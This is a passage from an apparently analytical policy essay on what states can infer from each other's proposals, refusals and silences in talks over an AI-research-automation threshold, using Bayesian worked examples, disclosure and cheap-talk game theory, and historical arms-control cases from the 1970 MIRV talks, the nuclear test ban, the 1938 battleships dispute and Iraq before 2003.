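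But the 11 percent depends on the payoffs. A leader that expects a lasting and safe lead would value racing much more. If it expects 9 from racing whatever its rival does, holding back is better only if p exceeds 90 percent. If racing is worth more than 10, no evidence of the rival's restraint would be enough. Such a leader also gains little from openness, since it doesn't want the treaty that openness would make possible. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. It will go ahead if it considers the two outcomes equally bad.

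There are two good replies to this objection. First, the lead may not last. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect major powers to reach AI milestones close together and to be unsure how large or durable any lead is. Second, a rival facing defeat can attack, steal or take risks with safety, so a leader may have to offer it something in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model of such bargains, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader then needs the laggard to know that the lead is real. But when the prize for winning is large, the two can avoid a race in this model only if the gap between them is within a limited range, and a leader may be too far ahead for that.

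The case for openness is therefore strongest for a leader that doubts its lead or fears the technology. Root (2026) likewise found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. A government that worries mainly about coming second has little reason to reveal how close its labs are.

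A government persuaded by Katzke and Futerman might still be cautious in talks, because they argue for accepting the exposure that comes from monitoring compliance with a treaty, rather than from negotiating one. They also expect a superintelligence project to be separate from ordinary AI work and to need huge data centres that satellites can see, so checking on it would expose little else. But satellites can't see how much of a lab's research AI does, and automated research takes place inside the same companies that make commercial products.

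Barnett's exchange applies before any treaty exists, but it would be lopsided if the two sides swapped only automation figures. China would reveal a secret and receive more precise versions of American figures it can largely find in the press. If American labs are ahead, the United States would have less to lose from the exchange than China, and Beijing might be harder to convince.

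## What can a rival infer from a proposal, an acceptance or a refusal?

A government that declines to swap automation figures still has to take positions in the talks, and a rival can treat each position as possible evidence about its labs. How much the rival learns depends on how differently a state close to automating AI research would behave from one far from it. The rival learns nothing from a proposed threshold if both would propose it, and learns that the state is close if only a close state would. Most moves fall between these two cases and give the rival partial evidence.

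### A worked example

Suppose states A and B are discussing a trigger that would require each government to pause any lab on its territory that passes the threshold. B wants to know whether A is near a threshold of 50 percent, and puts the probability at 0.40 based on published figures and its own intelligence. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

A proposes a threshold of 75 percent rather than 50. B expects a near state to ask for the higher figure seven times in ten, because it wants room to continue. It expects a far state to do so three times in ten, because an early limit costs a far state less. Bayes' rule combines B's old estimate with this evidence. In words, the probability that A is near is now the share of all high proposals that come from near states:

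P(near | high) = P(high | near) × P(near) / [P(high | near) × P(near) + P(high | far) × P(far)]

= (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 0.61

In a hundred such negotiations, the 40 near states would make 28 high proposals and the 60 far states would make 18, so 28 of the 46 high proposals would come from near states. Of the 54 low proposals, 12 would come from near states, so a low proposal lowers B's estimate to 0.22.

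Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and the toss of a fair coin has one bit. B starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about A and has an average of 0.86 left after a proposal, so the average leak is about 0.11 bits, or 12 percent of B's initial uncertainty.

B now makes a counter-offer of 60 percent, and A refuses. If near states refuse this offer eight times in ten and far states four times in ten, a refusal is twice as likely from a near state. The refusal therefore doubles the odds that A is near, from 28 to 18 to 56 to 18, a probability of 0.76. If A had accepted, B's estimate would have dropped to 0.34, lower than before the talks began.

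The figure of 0.76 holds only if the two moves are independent given A's type, meaning that once we know whether A is near or far, its first move does not help us predict its second. Suppose instead that every delegation opening at 75 percent has orders to refuse anything below 70. The refusal then follows from the proposal whether A is near or far, so B's estimate should stay at 0.61. A delegation's positions often come from a single set of instructions, so a rival that counts each refusal as fresh evidence will become too confident.

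B also has to guess how often near and far states make each move, because no trigger talks have taken place. If near states actually made a high proposal six times in ten and far states four times in ten, rather than seven and three, the proposal would raise B's estimate only to 0.50.

Even if its guesses are poor, B may be able to rank proposals. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) proves that one observation is evidence of a higher value than another, regardless of the observer's prior beliefs, exactly when the first becomes more likely relative to the second as the value rises. If more automated states are relatively more likely to propose higher thresholds across the whole scale, B can conclude that a proposal of 80 percent is stronger evidence of automation than one of 70 percent, even if its starting estimate of 0.40 was badly wrong.

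### How the consequence changes the inference

In the example, the near state has a reason to ask for a high threshold because it would have to pause first while the far state caught up. Suppose instead that both states had to pause as soon as any lab in either state passed the threshold. If A's best lab is at 45 percent and B's is at 20, a threshold of 50 would soon stop both and preserve A's lead for as long as the pause lasted. A might welcome that, but B would want a higher threshold to give it time to catch up.

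If near and far states therefore swap behaviour, the inferences reverse. A high proposal now lowers the estimated probability that A is near from 0.40 to 0.22, and a low one raises it to 0.61. The same proposal can be evidence for or against A being near, depending on who has to stop.

Even under the second kind of trigger, a near state that expects its lead to keep growing may not want to freeze it. B may not know whether A sees the pause as a burden or as protection. If B thinks the two equally likely, and near and far states make a given proposal seven and three times in ten respectively in one case, and three and seven times in ten in the other, both average five times in ten. B's estimate then stays at 0.40 whatever A proposes.

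B could try to find out why A refuses a threshold by proposing the same threshold with different duties attached. If A accepts a 50 percent threshold that requires it to send a letter but refuses one that requires it to pause, then A probably cares more about avoiding a pause than about keeping its level secret. If A refuses both, secrecy becomes a more likely explanation, although A may simply dislike binding duties.

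### Acceptance, delay and exemptions

An acceptance is informative because A could have held out for better terms. Milgrom gives the example of companies bidding for the right to drill for oil. The winner learns that none of its competitors thought the site was worth a higher bid, which is especially bad news if the winning bid was low. Likewise, if B proposes a strict limit and A agrees at once, B has reason to think that the limit would hold A back less than B had assumed. A near state might accept a mild limit too, so agreeing to a strict one is better evidence that A is far. This inference fails if A plans to cheat, because A could then accept almost any limit.

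Delay is harder to interpret. A near state may stall so that its lab can pass the threshold before the clause takes effect, while a far state may stall because it hopes to catch up. Either may be waiting for its companies to reply. If near states delay six times in ten and far states four, a delay raises B's probability that the other state is near from 0.40 to 0.50. B may learn more from which clauses are delayed. A delegation that answers on most clauses within a day but needs three weeks to decide whether "research decisions" should count has shown which measure worries its government.

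A state may also delay to look firm. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, notes that a government that seems too eager for an arms control deal may convince the other side that it will make concessions elsewhere. Weisiger suggests that China has a similar reason not to answer the hotline with Washington, because the more Americans stress the hotline's importance, the better silence signals resolve. A state could be slow to reply about a threshold for the same reason, regardless of what its labs can do.

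Requests for exemptions can reveal much more, because they tend to be specific. Suppose A asks to exclude "automated experiment selection in classified facilities", a request that one near state in ten would make but only one far state in a hundred. Because the request is ten times as likely from a near state, it raises B's estimate from 0.40 to 0.87. The average leak from this clause is only about 0.03 bits, less than a third of the leak from the opening proposal, because A will usually not ask. A government that looked only at average leaks would therefore miss how much it could reveal by making the request.

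### When silence counts as an admission

B might ask how automated A's leading lab is, and A might decline to answer. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed an argument around 1980, known as unravelling, which implies that A's refusal would reveal as much as a confession would.

Suppose A's level of AI research automation is equally likely to be 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent. A can prove its level, and it wants to seem as far from automation as possible. If A would stay silent at every level, B would guess the average, 40. A would therefore do better to disclose if it were at 10 or 30. Silence would then mean that A is at 50 or 70, so B would guess 60. That gives A a reason to disclose at 50 too, so if A is still silent, B can conclude that it is at 70.

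In Milgrom's model of a salesman and a buyer, the salesman can be as vague as he likes but cannot lie, and the buyer assumes the worst consistent with what he says. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", and it applies to vague answers as well as silence. A delegation that says no lab in its country is above 50 percent should therefore expect its rival to assume that one is at 50.

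The argument depends on several conditions that trigger talks would probably not meet. The sender must be able to prove its claim, and the listener must be able to tell when the sender is holding something back. Disclosure itself must have no drawbacks for the sender, and the sender must know which answer the listener would reward.

A state can prove a high level of AI research automation more easily than a low one. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel 2007) considers senders who want to be taken for a higher type than they are. If each can prove that its type is at least as high as it really is, the highest types disclose first, then the next highest, until silence marks a sender as the lowest type. If each can prove only that its type is no higher than it really is, the option is of little use, because few of these senders want to be taken for a lower type. A state can prove that AI does at least half the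 research at some lab by showing the lab's records. To prove that AI does no more than 30 percent anywhere, it would have to rule out every other lab and every secret project. So if a state would like to seem close to the trigger but offers no proof, a rival can plausibly infer that it isn't close. The same silence is much weaker evidence against a state that would like to seem far from the trigger, since that state may be unable to prove that it is far.

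A delegation may also have nothing to disclose. As far as the public record shows, a ministry may well have no measure of automation at its private labs. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reports, as a common finding of earlier work, that unravelling fails when the listener does not know how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none. In the example with four levels, suppose there is an even chance that A's ministry has no figures for its labs. Informed states at 10 and 30 still disclose, but those at 50 and 70 can stay silent because B cannot tell them from uninformed states. B's best guess on hearing nothing falls from 70 to about 47.

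The logs that prove a lab's level of automation could also reveal its methods. If A dislikes this as much as seeming 15 points more automated, unravelling can stop with the states at 50 and 70 both silent. Disclosing 50 would be as bad for A as letting B believe 65, while silence leads B to guess only 60. If A dislikes revealing its methods only as much as seeming 5 points more automated, the state at 50 discloses and silence again means 70. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) likewise show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that such drawbacks alone need not prevent full disclosure, particularly when there is a substantial chance of extremely bad values.

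In their model, the sender knows its cost of disclosing evidence but the listener does not, and a sender with no evidence is treated as facing an infinite cost. Data on company earnings forecasts fit this account. Managers disclose a good deal of bad news, whereas if they all faced the same known cost, only those with better news would disclose. Governments have different aims from companies trying to raise a share price, but outsiders are likely to find a ministry's reasons for secrecy at least as hard to judge.

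A state may not know which answer would help it. If it admits to being near the trigger, it may provoke sabotage, and if it admits to being far from it, it may get worse terms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* argues for staying quiet when the audience's preferences are uncertain. A state that cannot predict B's reaction may therefore say nothing, however much of its AI research it has automated. B would then be wrong to conclude from the silence that the state is near the trigger.

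Finally, B could exploit an honest answer by offering A only the minimum it would accept. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible remedy for AI systems that negotiate with each other. Each system could reveal private information only on condition that doing so would not leave it worse off, and the systems might be able to verify this condition by reading each other's code. Government delegations can't be checked this way, so they may stay silent for fear of exploitation, which has little to do with how automated their labs are.

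### Cheap talk

A state can still make a claim it cannot prove. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where senders can lie freely, as one end of a range, and unravelling models, where senders can withhold evidence but not lie, as the other. A remark over dinner that "our labs are years away from 50 percent" is close to cheap talk.

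Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why such remarks achieve little between rivals. If one state would moderate its demands whenever the other announced that it was strong, the other would announce this whether or not it was true. The first state would learn nothing from the announcement and should ignore it. Fearon also notes that states can have reasons both to exaggerate and to conceal their capabilities, so B may not even know whether to adjust what it hears up or down.

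*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that when an informed party's interests differ somewhat from the listener's, its cheap talk will in effect report only a range. The ranges can be narrower when the two sides' interests are closer. In the standard textbook version of the model, every level from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and what it wants. If A would like B to act as though A's level were 10 points higher than it is, A can credibly convey at most whether its level is above or below 30 percent. If the gap is 25 points or more, A cannot credibly convey anything about its level.

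If A is at exactly 30 percent, it wants B to act as if A were at 40. The lower message leads B to guess 15, the middle of its range, and the upper message leads B to guess 65. Both guesses are 25 points from 40, so A is indifferent between the messages. A prefers the lower message when it is below 30 and the upper one when it is above 30, so B can believe whichever one A sends.

Cheap talk conveys no information when the two sides' interests are completely opposed, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture *Cheap Talk*. But rivals negotiating a trigger would share at least an interest in avoiding a catastrophe. Farrell and Rabin's paper *Cheap Talk* (1996) rejects both the view that talk is never credible and the view that it generally works.

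A state's statements can also be more informative when the talks cover a second issue. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2010) models states bargaining over two issues at once, and finds that a statement can then change a rival's beliefs dramatically even if making it carries no penalty. Suppose the talks cover both an automation threshold and chip export controls. If A says it cares far more about the chips, it weakens its claim to a favourable threshold. A near state that feared an early pause would hesitate to say this, so B has some reason to believe it. US-China talks on AI have excluded export controls, which removes one such opportunity.

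A formal proposal carries some risk, because the other side might accept it. If A is near and proposes 50 percent to seem far, it may have to stop its own lab. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how such costly signals could help the United States convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty it identifies is that a state's "type", meaning its intentions, can change after it has sent the signal. The problem is at least as acute for automation. A state that honestly shows in spring that it is far may be near by autumn, and B's inferences will then be out of date.

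### Feigned weakness and pooling

Near states have a reason to copy far ones if a rival that knew the truth would take countermeasures. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) analyses this incentive in a model of a crisis that may end in war. A state that is either strong or weak demands a share of a prize. Its opponent can accept the demand, or reject it and fight. Before fighting, the opponent can pay to arm itself, which is worthwhile only if the state is likely enough to be strong.

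A strong state gets a better deal if its opponent knows its strength, but if the talks fail it would rather face an opponent that has not prepared. In Slantchev's model, it sometimes hides its strength by making the modest demand a weak state would make. The case behind the model is China's decision in 1950 to hide its troops in Korea rather than display them to deter the American advance.

Suppose, to illustrate the deception, that the opponent initially puts the chance that the state is strong at 0.40. A strong state would win a war with probability 0.9 if the opponent is unarmed and 0.7 if it is armed. For a weak state, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.25. Each side loses 5 percent of the prize by fighting, and the opponent loses another 10 percent by arming. With these values, the opponent arms only if it thinks the chance that the state is strong is above one in three.

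The strong state can reveal its strength by demanding 85 percent of the prize, or imitate a weak state by demanding 55 percent. In one equilibrium, the opponent rejects the large demand three times in four and arms, while it rejects the small demand half the time and does not arm. The strong state expects the equivalent of 70 percent of the prize either way, and it makes the small demand three times in four. If 40 of every hundred states are strong, 30 strong states and all 60 weak ones make the small demand. After seeing that demand, the opponent lowers its estimate of the chance that it faces a strong state from 40 percent to one third, which is just low enough that it does not arm.

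In talks about a trigger, proposing a high threshold corresponds to making the large demand in Slantchev's model, and sabotage, tighter export controls or a crash programme correspond to arming. The comparison is loose, because a state that feigns weakness in the model accepts a smaller share of a prize, while a state that agrees to a low threshold in trigger talks may have to pause its lab. Feigning would suit a near state best if it expected the talks to fail, because it would lose little by proposing a 50 percent threshold and its rival would leave its labs alone for longer.

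Slantchev concludes that the absence of a costly signal of strength is not clear proof of weakness. In the first example, B lowered its estimate to 0.22 after a low proposal because it assumed that near states make one only three times in ten. If near states feint more often and make low proposals six times in ten, B's estimate falls only to 0.36. At seven in ten, near and far states behave identically (pooling), and B's estimate stays at 0.40. States could also pool on purpose, as a negotiating tactic.

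A strong state feints less often when its opponent already suspects that it is strong. If the opponent initially put the chance of strength at 0.60 rather than 0.40, the strong state in the example would make the small demand only a third of the time. A strong state also feints less often when preparing against it would help the opponent more, because the opponent then arms on slight suspicion and deception gains little. If B would tighten export controls anyway, A has less reason to hide that it is near the trigger.

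Slantchev also suggests that democracies may be at a disadvantage because they find it hard to conceal their resolve. Something similar applies to capability, since American delegates could hardly pretend that AI did little of the research at their country's labs when METR and the companies have published so much about it. A Chinese delegation could do so more easily. Slantchev's model has other equilibria in which strong states always reveal themselves, or weak ones sometimes bluff by making large demands. B would need to know which pattern A was following to interpret any proposal.

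### Why a rival's warning can look manipulative

Suppose A's lab sees something alarming at 45 percent automation, and A asks for a pause at 50 percent. B knows that this pause would also preserve A's lead, so it may suspect A of exaggerating the danger even if A is telling the truth.

Suppose state B thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a serious danger at 50 percent automation. If B expects state A to warn nine times in ten when the danger is real and one time in ten when it isn't, a warning raises B's estimate to 69 percent. If B instead expects A to warn six times in ten when there is no danger, because a pause would suit A, the same warning raises the estimate only to 27 percent, even if A's evidence is equally good.

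*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, models this problem with two competing labs. Each lab has a private system for detecting danger, and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other lab. The model produces a "hysteresis trap", in which both labs set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together.

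The model also shows that a lab can damage its credibility by sharing only the evidence that makes a danger look worse, because its rival learns to discount whatever it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A warning from a near state would therefore be most credible to another near state, whose labs might soon see the same evidence. A far state could not test the evidence and would have the most reason to suspect a trick.

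A state can manipulate its rival without lying. In one example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player chooses between the left and right branches of a game by comparing their worst outcomes. Its opponent truthfully commits to what it will do if the player goes left, which rules out the worst outcome there. The player then goes left, and the opponent's payoff rises from 2 to 3. In trigger talks, A could truthfully report that its models failed a safety test at 45 percent but leave out that its engineers fixed the fault a month later. B would need to ask what A had left out as well as whether the report was true.

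B may accept all of A's evidence and still refuse the pause because it thinks that stopping would let A win, so A should not assume that a refusal means B disbelieved the warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which the winner takes nearly everything. In that model, even a limited disaster that convinces the players of the danger barely reduces the pressure to deploy first, unless it also changes what they stand to gain or lose. Under some beliefs, such a disaster speeds up the race.

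### Other explanations for the same move

In statistics, a confounder is something that affects the evidence and so distorts what an observer infers from it. In trigger talks, the most likely confounders are domestic politics, a government's ignorance of its own labs, and secrets unrelated to automation. The table uses the first example, where B's estimate starts at 0.40, to show how two of these would affect that estimate after A proposes 75 percent.

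| Situation | Near states that propose 75 percent | Far states that propose 75 percent | B's estimate that A is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70% | 30% | 0.61 |
| In half of all cases, a domestic lobby dictates the high proposal | 85% | 65% | 0.47 |
| The ministry is wrong about its own labs three times in ten | 58% | 42% | 0.48 |
| The ministry knows nothing about its own labs | 50% | 50% | 0.40 |

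The lobby makes a high proposal much less informative, but a low proposal is still just as informative. Only governments that the lobby did not influence now make low proposals, and near and far states among them differ as much as before, so a low proposal still lowers B's estimate to 0.22. The ministry's errors make both proposals less informative. If it is wrong three times in ten, a low proposal lowers B's estimate only to 0.33.

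Domestic politics or bargaining strategy can lead a state to refuse a threshold, whatever its AI capabilities. Weisiger expects that a significant faction in Congress would oppose almost any arms control agreement a president reached, and says that some Russian officials would rather save nuclear arms control as leverage in talks on Ukraine. A Chinese delegation might similarly withhold agreement to a threshold in the hope of trading it for looser chip controls. American officials have said that they do not want the dialogue with China to lead to global governance of AI. The US would therefore be likely to refuse any binding threshold whether American labs were close to it or far from it, and Beijing should learn little from the refusal.

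A state might make the same refusals to protect other secrets. In the example, A might reject an audit of computing records because the records would reveal a weapons project at the same data centre or an intelligence source. A cannot easily explain this without giving the secret away. B can look for a pattern, such as whether A objects to every audit or only to those that count automated research, but A may have the same objection to both kinds.

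To allow for these explanations, B must know a good deal about how A's government works, and B may get this wrong. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers viewed AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. These military researchers consistently treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. An analyst with that view might mistake an American position based on guesswork for one based on inside knowledge.

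## Did positions in past arms talks reveal what each side had?

Past arms talks offer a partial check on these inferences, because archives sometimes show what capabilities a state had when it took a position. The disputes over multiple-warhead missiles, nuclear tests, battleships and Iraq's weapons each raise the questions of whether the position matched the state's real capabilities and whether the rival learned anything new.

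### Multiple-warhead missiles, 1970

American and Soviet delegations met in Vienna in April 1970 for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. One of the hardest subjects was the MIRV, a set of warheads that one missile carries and sends to separate targets. The United States had been flight-testing MIRVs since August 1968, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested one. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), the United States proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs but not their production, while the Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing.

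Each side's offer left it free to do what it most needed to do. The American terms would have let US factories keep making MIRVs, which already worked, but would have prevented Soviet engineers from developing their own. A member of the American delegation later told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that the United States could legally have built up thousands of MIRVs under its own proposal. The Soviet terms would have stopped American production and given Soviet engineers time to catch up. Someone who saw only the two offers could have guessed which state had already tested MIRVs.

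The American offer to ban MIRVs did not reflect what the White House wanted. The Senate had voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling on both sides to stop deploying offensive and defensive weapons, but President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wanted to keep MIRVs. According to Kieninger, they designed an offer that would satisfy Congress and that Moscow would refuse. They demanded on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union had rejected as too intrusive, and left production out of the ban to make a refusal certain. Arms Control Wonk (2009) lists further conditions, such as dismantling early warning radars. It also quotes Kissinger's memoirs, in which he wrote that the offer would give the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations".

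The United States could have made a different offer with the same arsenal if another faction in Washington had prevailed. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to ban MIRVs altogether, while the Pentagon wanted to keep them. A week before the talks, the administration still had no agreed position. Nixon grew bored with the discussion and left the choice to Kissinger.

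The State Department's case for a ban started from the same American lead. Spiers (1970) warned in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a memorandum of 13 March, that the lead would not last, because the large Soviet SS-9 missile could carry seven times the payload of the American Minuteman. Without limits, the Soviet Union could have up to 3,300 warheads able to destroy hardened targets by the end of the decade. A state that is ahead but expects to be overtaken has good reason to want a full ban. Washington's offer therefore reflected the White House's confidence in its lead as well as the lead itself.

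Ease of verification could also explain the two offers. Kissinger's staff argued in *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) that the United States had tried to limit testing and deployment because these were the easiest activities to verify. Spiers had similarly argued before the talks that outsiders could monitor flight tests, but that checking a ban on deployment alone would require inspecting the warheads on deployed missiles. On this reasoning, the United States might have asked for a test ban even if it had never tested a MIRV.

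The briefing notes are weaker evidence than the Spiers memorandum, because Kissinger's staff wrote them to defend finished agreements against critics. Concerns about verification also do not explain why Washington refused to let its delegation add a production ban to the proposal. The delegate interviewed by WGBH said the delegation had not asked to withdraw anything, including the demand for inspections. A production ban would have been hard to check, but it would not have made tests harder to monitor.

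The Soviet offer gave away little about Soviet missile tests, because the United States was already watching those tests. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* describes a test on 18 April 1969, in which the Soviet Union fired an SS-9 of a type that carried three re-entry vehicles into the Pacific. Four Soviet range ships formed a large rectangle around the impact area, and an American destroyer was inside it. Time's *Busload of Megatons* soon reported the destroyer's presence and the three warheads to the public.

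It was still uncertain whether the Soviet Union could steer the three warheads to separate targets. Nixon told reporters that the warheads' "footprints" matched the layout of American missile silos. History News Network's *The Appalling Story of the Nixon Administration’s Decision to Bully the CIA* says that the CIA's director, Richard Helms, held that the Soviet Union had not tested MIRVs, and that the White House pressed him to water down his agency's estimates. An intelligence estimate in the Nixon Library described the purpose of the tests as unclear. In March 1970 the State Department and the Pentagon still disagreed about how far the tests had advanced.

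The Soviet position in Vienna could have helped settle that argument. A state that had finished developing MIRVs would have had less need to keep testing them, so the Soviet offer supported Helms. Moscow's refusal of the American offer was almost worthless as evidence, because Moscow would probably have refused those inspections however many tests it had done. Its own offer was more informative because Moscow chose the wording. But Spiers had predicted a month earlier that Moscow might reject a test ban because it would be unable to catch up, so the offer mostly confirmed what the State Department already believed.

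Moscow learned even less about American capabilities. The House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings on MIRVs in July and August 1969. Time reported that the United States had successfully tested them on two types of missile and planned to put them on 500 Minuteman missiles and 496 submarine missiles.

The White House had hoped to learn more than it revealed. In July 1969 Nixon instructed Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, to "explore the Soviet intentions without yourself placing on the table the full range" of possible arrangements. Nixon barred the delegation from raising MIRVs at the exploratory talks in Helsinki that winter. The Soviet delegation did not raise them either. Smith thought the Soviets might be expecting Congress and the American public to force the issue, so their silence was not reliable evidence of either weakness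 or strength.

The White House made an offer that Moscow was bound to refuse, so it also lost the chance to learn what Moscow would accept. The State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* records that on 20 May 1970 Smith asked for more freedom to explore Soviet reactions to changes in the American position. A presidential advisory committee later pointed out that the United States had never proposed a test ban without on-site inspections, according to a document published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

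It is still unclear whether Moscow would have agreed to a test ban. Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's chief of staff, thought after speaking to Soviet negotiators that Moscow had not yet decided. He told the National Security Archive that nobody will ever know because the United States never tried. According to the WGBH interview, which may also be with Garthoff, senior Soviet officials believed their government would have agreed.

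The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. Its earlier insistence on keeping the right to test was a fair sign that it planned to do so. But the offer didn't show how quickly it would act, and Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged the speed of the Soviet programme. By March 1973 Kissinger was warning that, without limits on Soviet MIRVs, the United States would have "an unbelievable strategic problem".

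### The nuclear test ban, 1994–1996

In the MIRV talks, the two sides disagreed about which activities to ban. In the talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban, which opened in Geneva in January 1994, the five recognised nuclear powers also disagreed about how large a nuclear yield a permitted experiment could have. They discussed this limit privately. The figures come from later accounts that do not fully agree, so they are best treated as approximate.

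| State | Limit it reportedly wanted (TNT equivalent) | What this would have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 pounds | Checks that a warhead would not produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive went off by accident |
| Britain | About 100 pounds | Similar safety checks, with more room for an unexpectedly high yield |
| Russia | About 10 tons | Safety checks and, for an experienced state, work on very small fission weapons |
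| France | 100 to 200 tons, or more in some accounts | Some development work on the fission stage of a hydrogen bomb |

China's main demand was for an exemption, which would have allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as large engineering projects.

The largest figure, 200 tons, is about 100,000 times the smallest, 4 pounds. These figures may seem to rank the states' weapons programmes, with the most advanced state asking for the least. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and had the best computers for simulating new ones, so it could give up most further testing more easily than France, which had carried out about 200.

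But the ranking does not hold for Britain and Russia. Britain had carried out only 45 tests, yet it asked for far less than Russia, which had inherited the results of 715 Soviet tests. Britain could manage with so few tests because it worked closely with the United States and had long tested at the American site in Nevada. The figures therefore reflected how much more testing each state thought it needed, and only loosely how advanced its weapons were.

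Positions also depended on who in each government put them forward. In mid-1995 the Pentagon favoured a limit of 500 tons, more than 200,000 times the 4 pounds that American diplomats had been defending. Although the arsenal was the same, a foreign analyst who heard only the diplomats' figure could have concluded that American weapons scientists were content with tiny experiments, while the Pentagon's figure alone could have suggested that they doubted their stockpile.

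The 500-ton figure had a technical basis. Modern warheads inject a little fusion fuel into the fission stage to boost its yield, and JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reported in August 1995 that tests of up to 500 tons would show the fuel igniting and starting to burn. JASON thought that tests too small to start boosting had limited value for the United States. Ten tons is well below the yield needed to start boosting, and France's 100 to 200 tons probably is too. A limit can therefore reveal which physical process a state wants to study, if the rival knows roughly what yield that process requires.

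France then went from the highest figure to zero. In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced a final series of tests in the Pacific, and on 10 August France backed a ban on every nuclear explosion, however small. President Bill Clinton did the same the next day, and Britain followed in September. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996. France accepted a strict limit once it expected to get the data it wanted before the limit applied, much as the United States could offer to ban MIRV tests when it hardly needed more of them.

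No public evidence shows that any of the five learned a secret from these figures. France announced its tests in advance, and seismometers around the world could detect them. A rival might have learned from the French figure which kind of experiment France valued, but would have found it hard to tell this from ordinary bargaining. By the time the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, all five had accepted a ban on explosions of any yield, so their formal positions no longer differed.

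### Battleships, 1938

Japan's refusal to describe its battleships is the closest historical match to the argument that silence amounts to an admission. The other naval powers had told Japan beforehand that they would treat its silence as an admission.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s relied on spies and newspapers to catch cheats. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1921 paper in which the British Admiralty expected to hear "from one source or another" of any new battleship. In 1932 the Admiralty conceded that a small excess in tonnage might escape notice but thought a large one would be "readily detected".

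Japan left the naval treaty system at the end of 1936. Britain, France and the United States had signed a new treaty in London that limited battleships to 35,000 tons, but an "escalator clause" let them build larger ships if a state outside the treaty did. On 5 February 1938 the three governments sent notes to Tokyo about persistent reports that Japan was building beyond the treaty's limits. They asked Japan to assure them by 20 February that it was not, and said that otherwise they would have to assume the reports were true.

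Japan declined on 12 February, saying that it had no wish to threaten anyone, that exchanging information would do little for disarmament unless the powers also limited the size of their fleets, and that its refusal did not prove it was building oversized ships. The three powers invoked the escalator clause on 31 March and raised their limit to 45,000 tons on 30 June.

They were right about Japan, which had laid the keel of the *Yamato* in November 1937 and begun a sister ship, the *Musashi*, two days before they invoked the clause. Each ship had a standard displacement of about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, larger than the 16-inch maximum in the London treaty.

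But the refusal did not show how far Japan had gone. The new limit was still some 19,000 tons below the ships Japan was building. That gap is only a rough measure of what the three powers didn't know, because they also had to consider the cost of larger ships, and Britain wanted to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. Still, Japan screened its shipyards, and the Allied navies established the true size of the ships only after the war. The Admiralty had correctly expected outsiders to hear about a new battleship, but it had been too confident that they could measure it. An honest answer from Japan would have revealed the ships' size, which was a more valuable secret than their existence.

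The refusal may also have added little to the reports that prompted the question. Japan had demanded naval equality with Britain and the United States since 1934 and objected to the whole treaty system, so it might have refused to answer even if its ships had weighed 35,000 tons. The three governments already suspected the ships they asked about in their notes, and Japan's reply gave them grounds to act on that suspicion. The United States had its own reasons to want such grounds, since President Franklin Roosevelt had asked Congress in January 1938 for a larger navy.

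### Iraq before 2003

Senior American officials drew the wrong conclusion from Iraq's resistance to weapons inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors to check. Iraq obstructed some of the most intrusive inspections for years, which the officials took as evidence that it was hiding weapons. But Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, although it planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

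Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein's government was mainly protecting Saddam himself. The United States was covertly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had a reason to enter them, but a visit could also reveal how his guards protected him.

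Captured recordings support this account. In them, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces or to sites connected with the Special Security Office, which ran Saddam's personal security.

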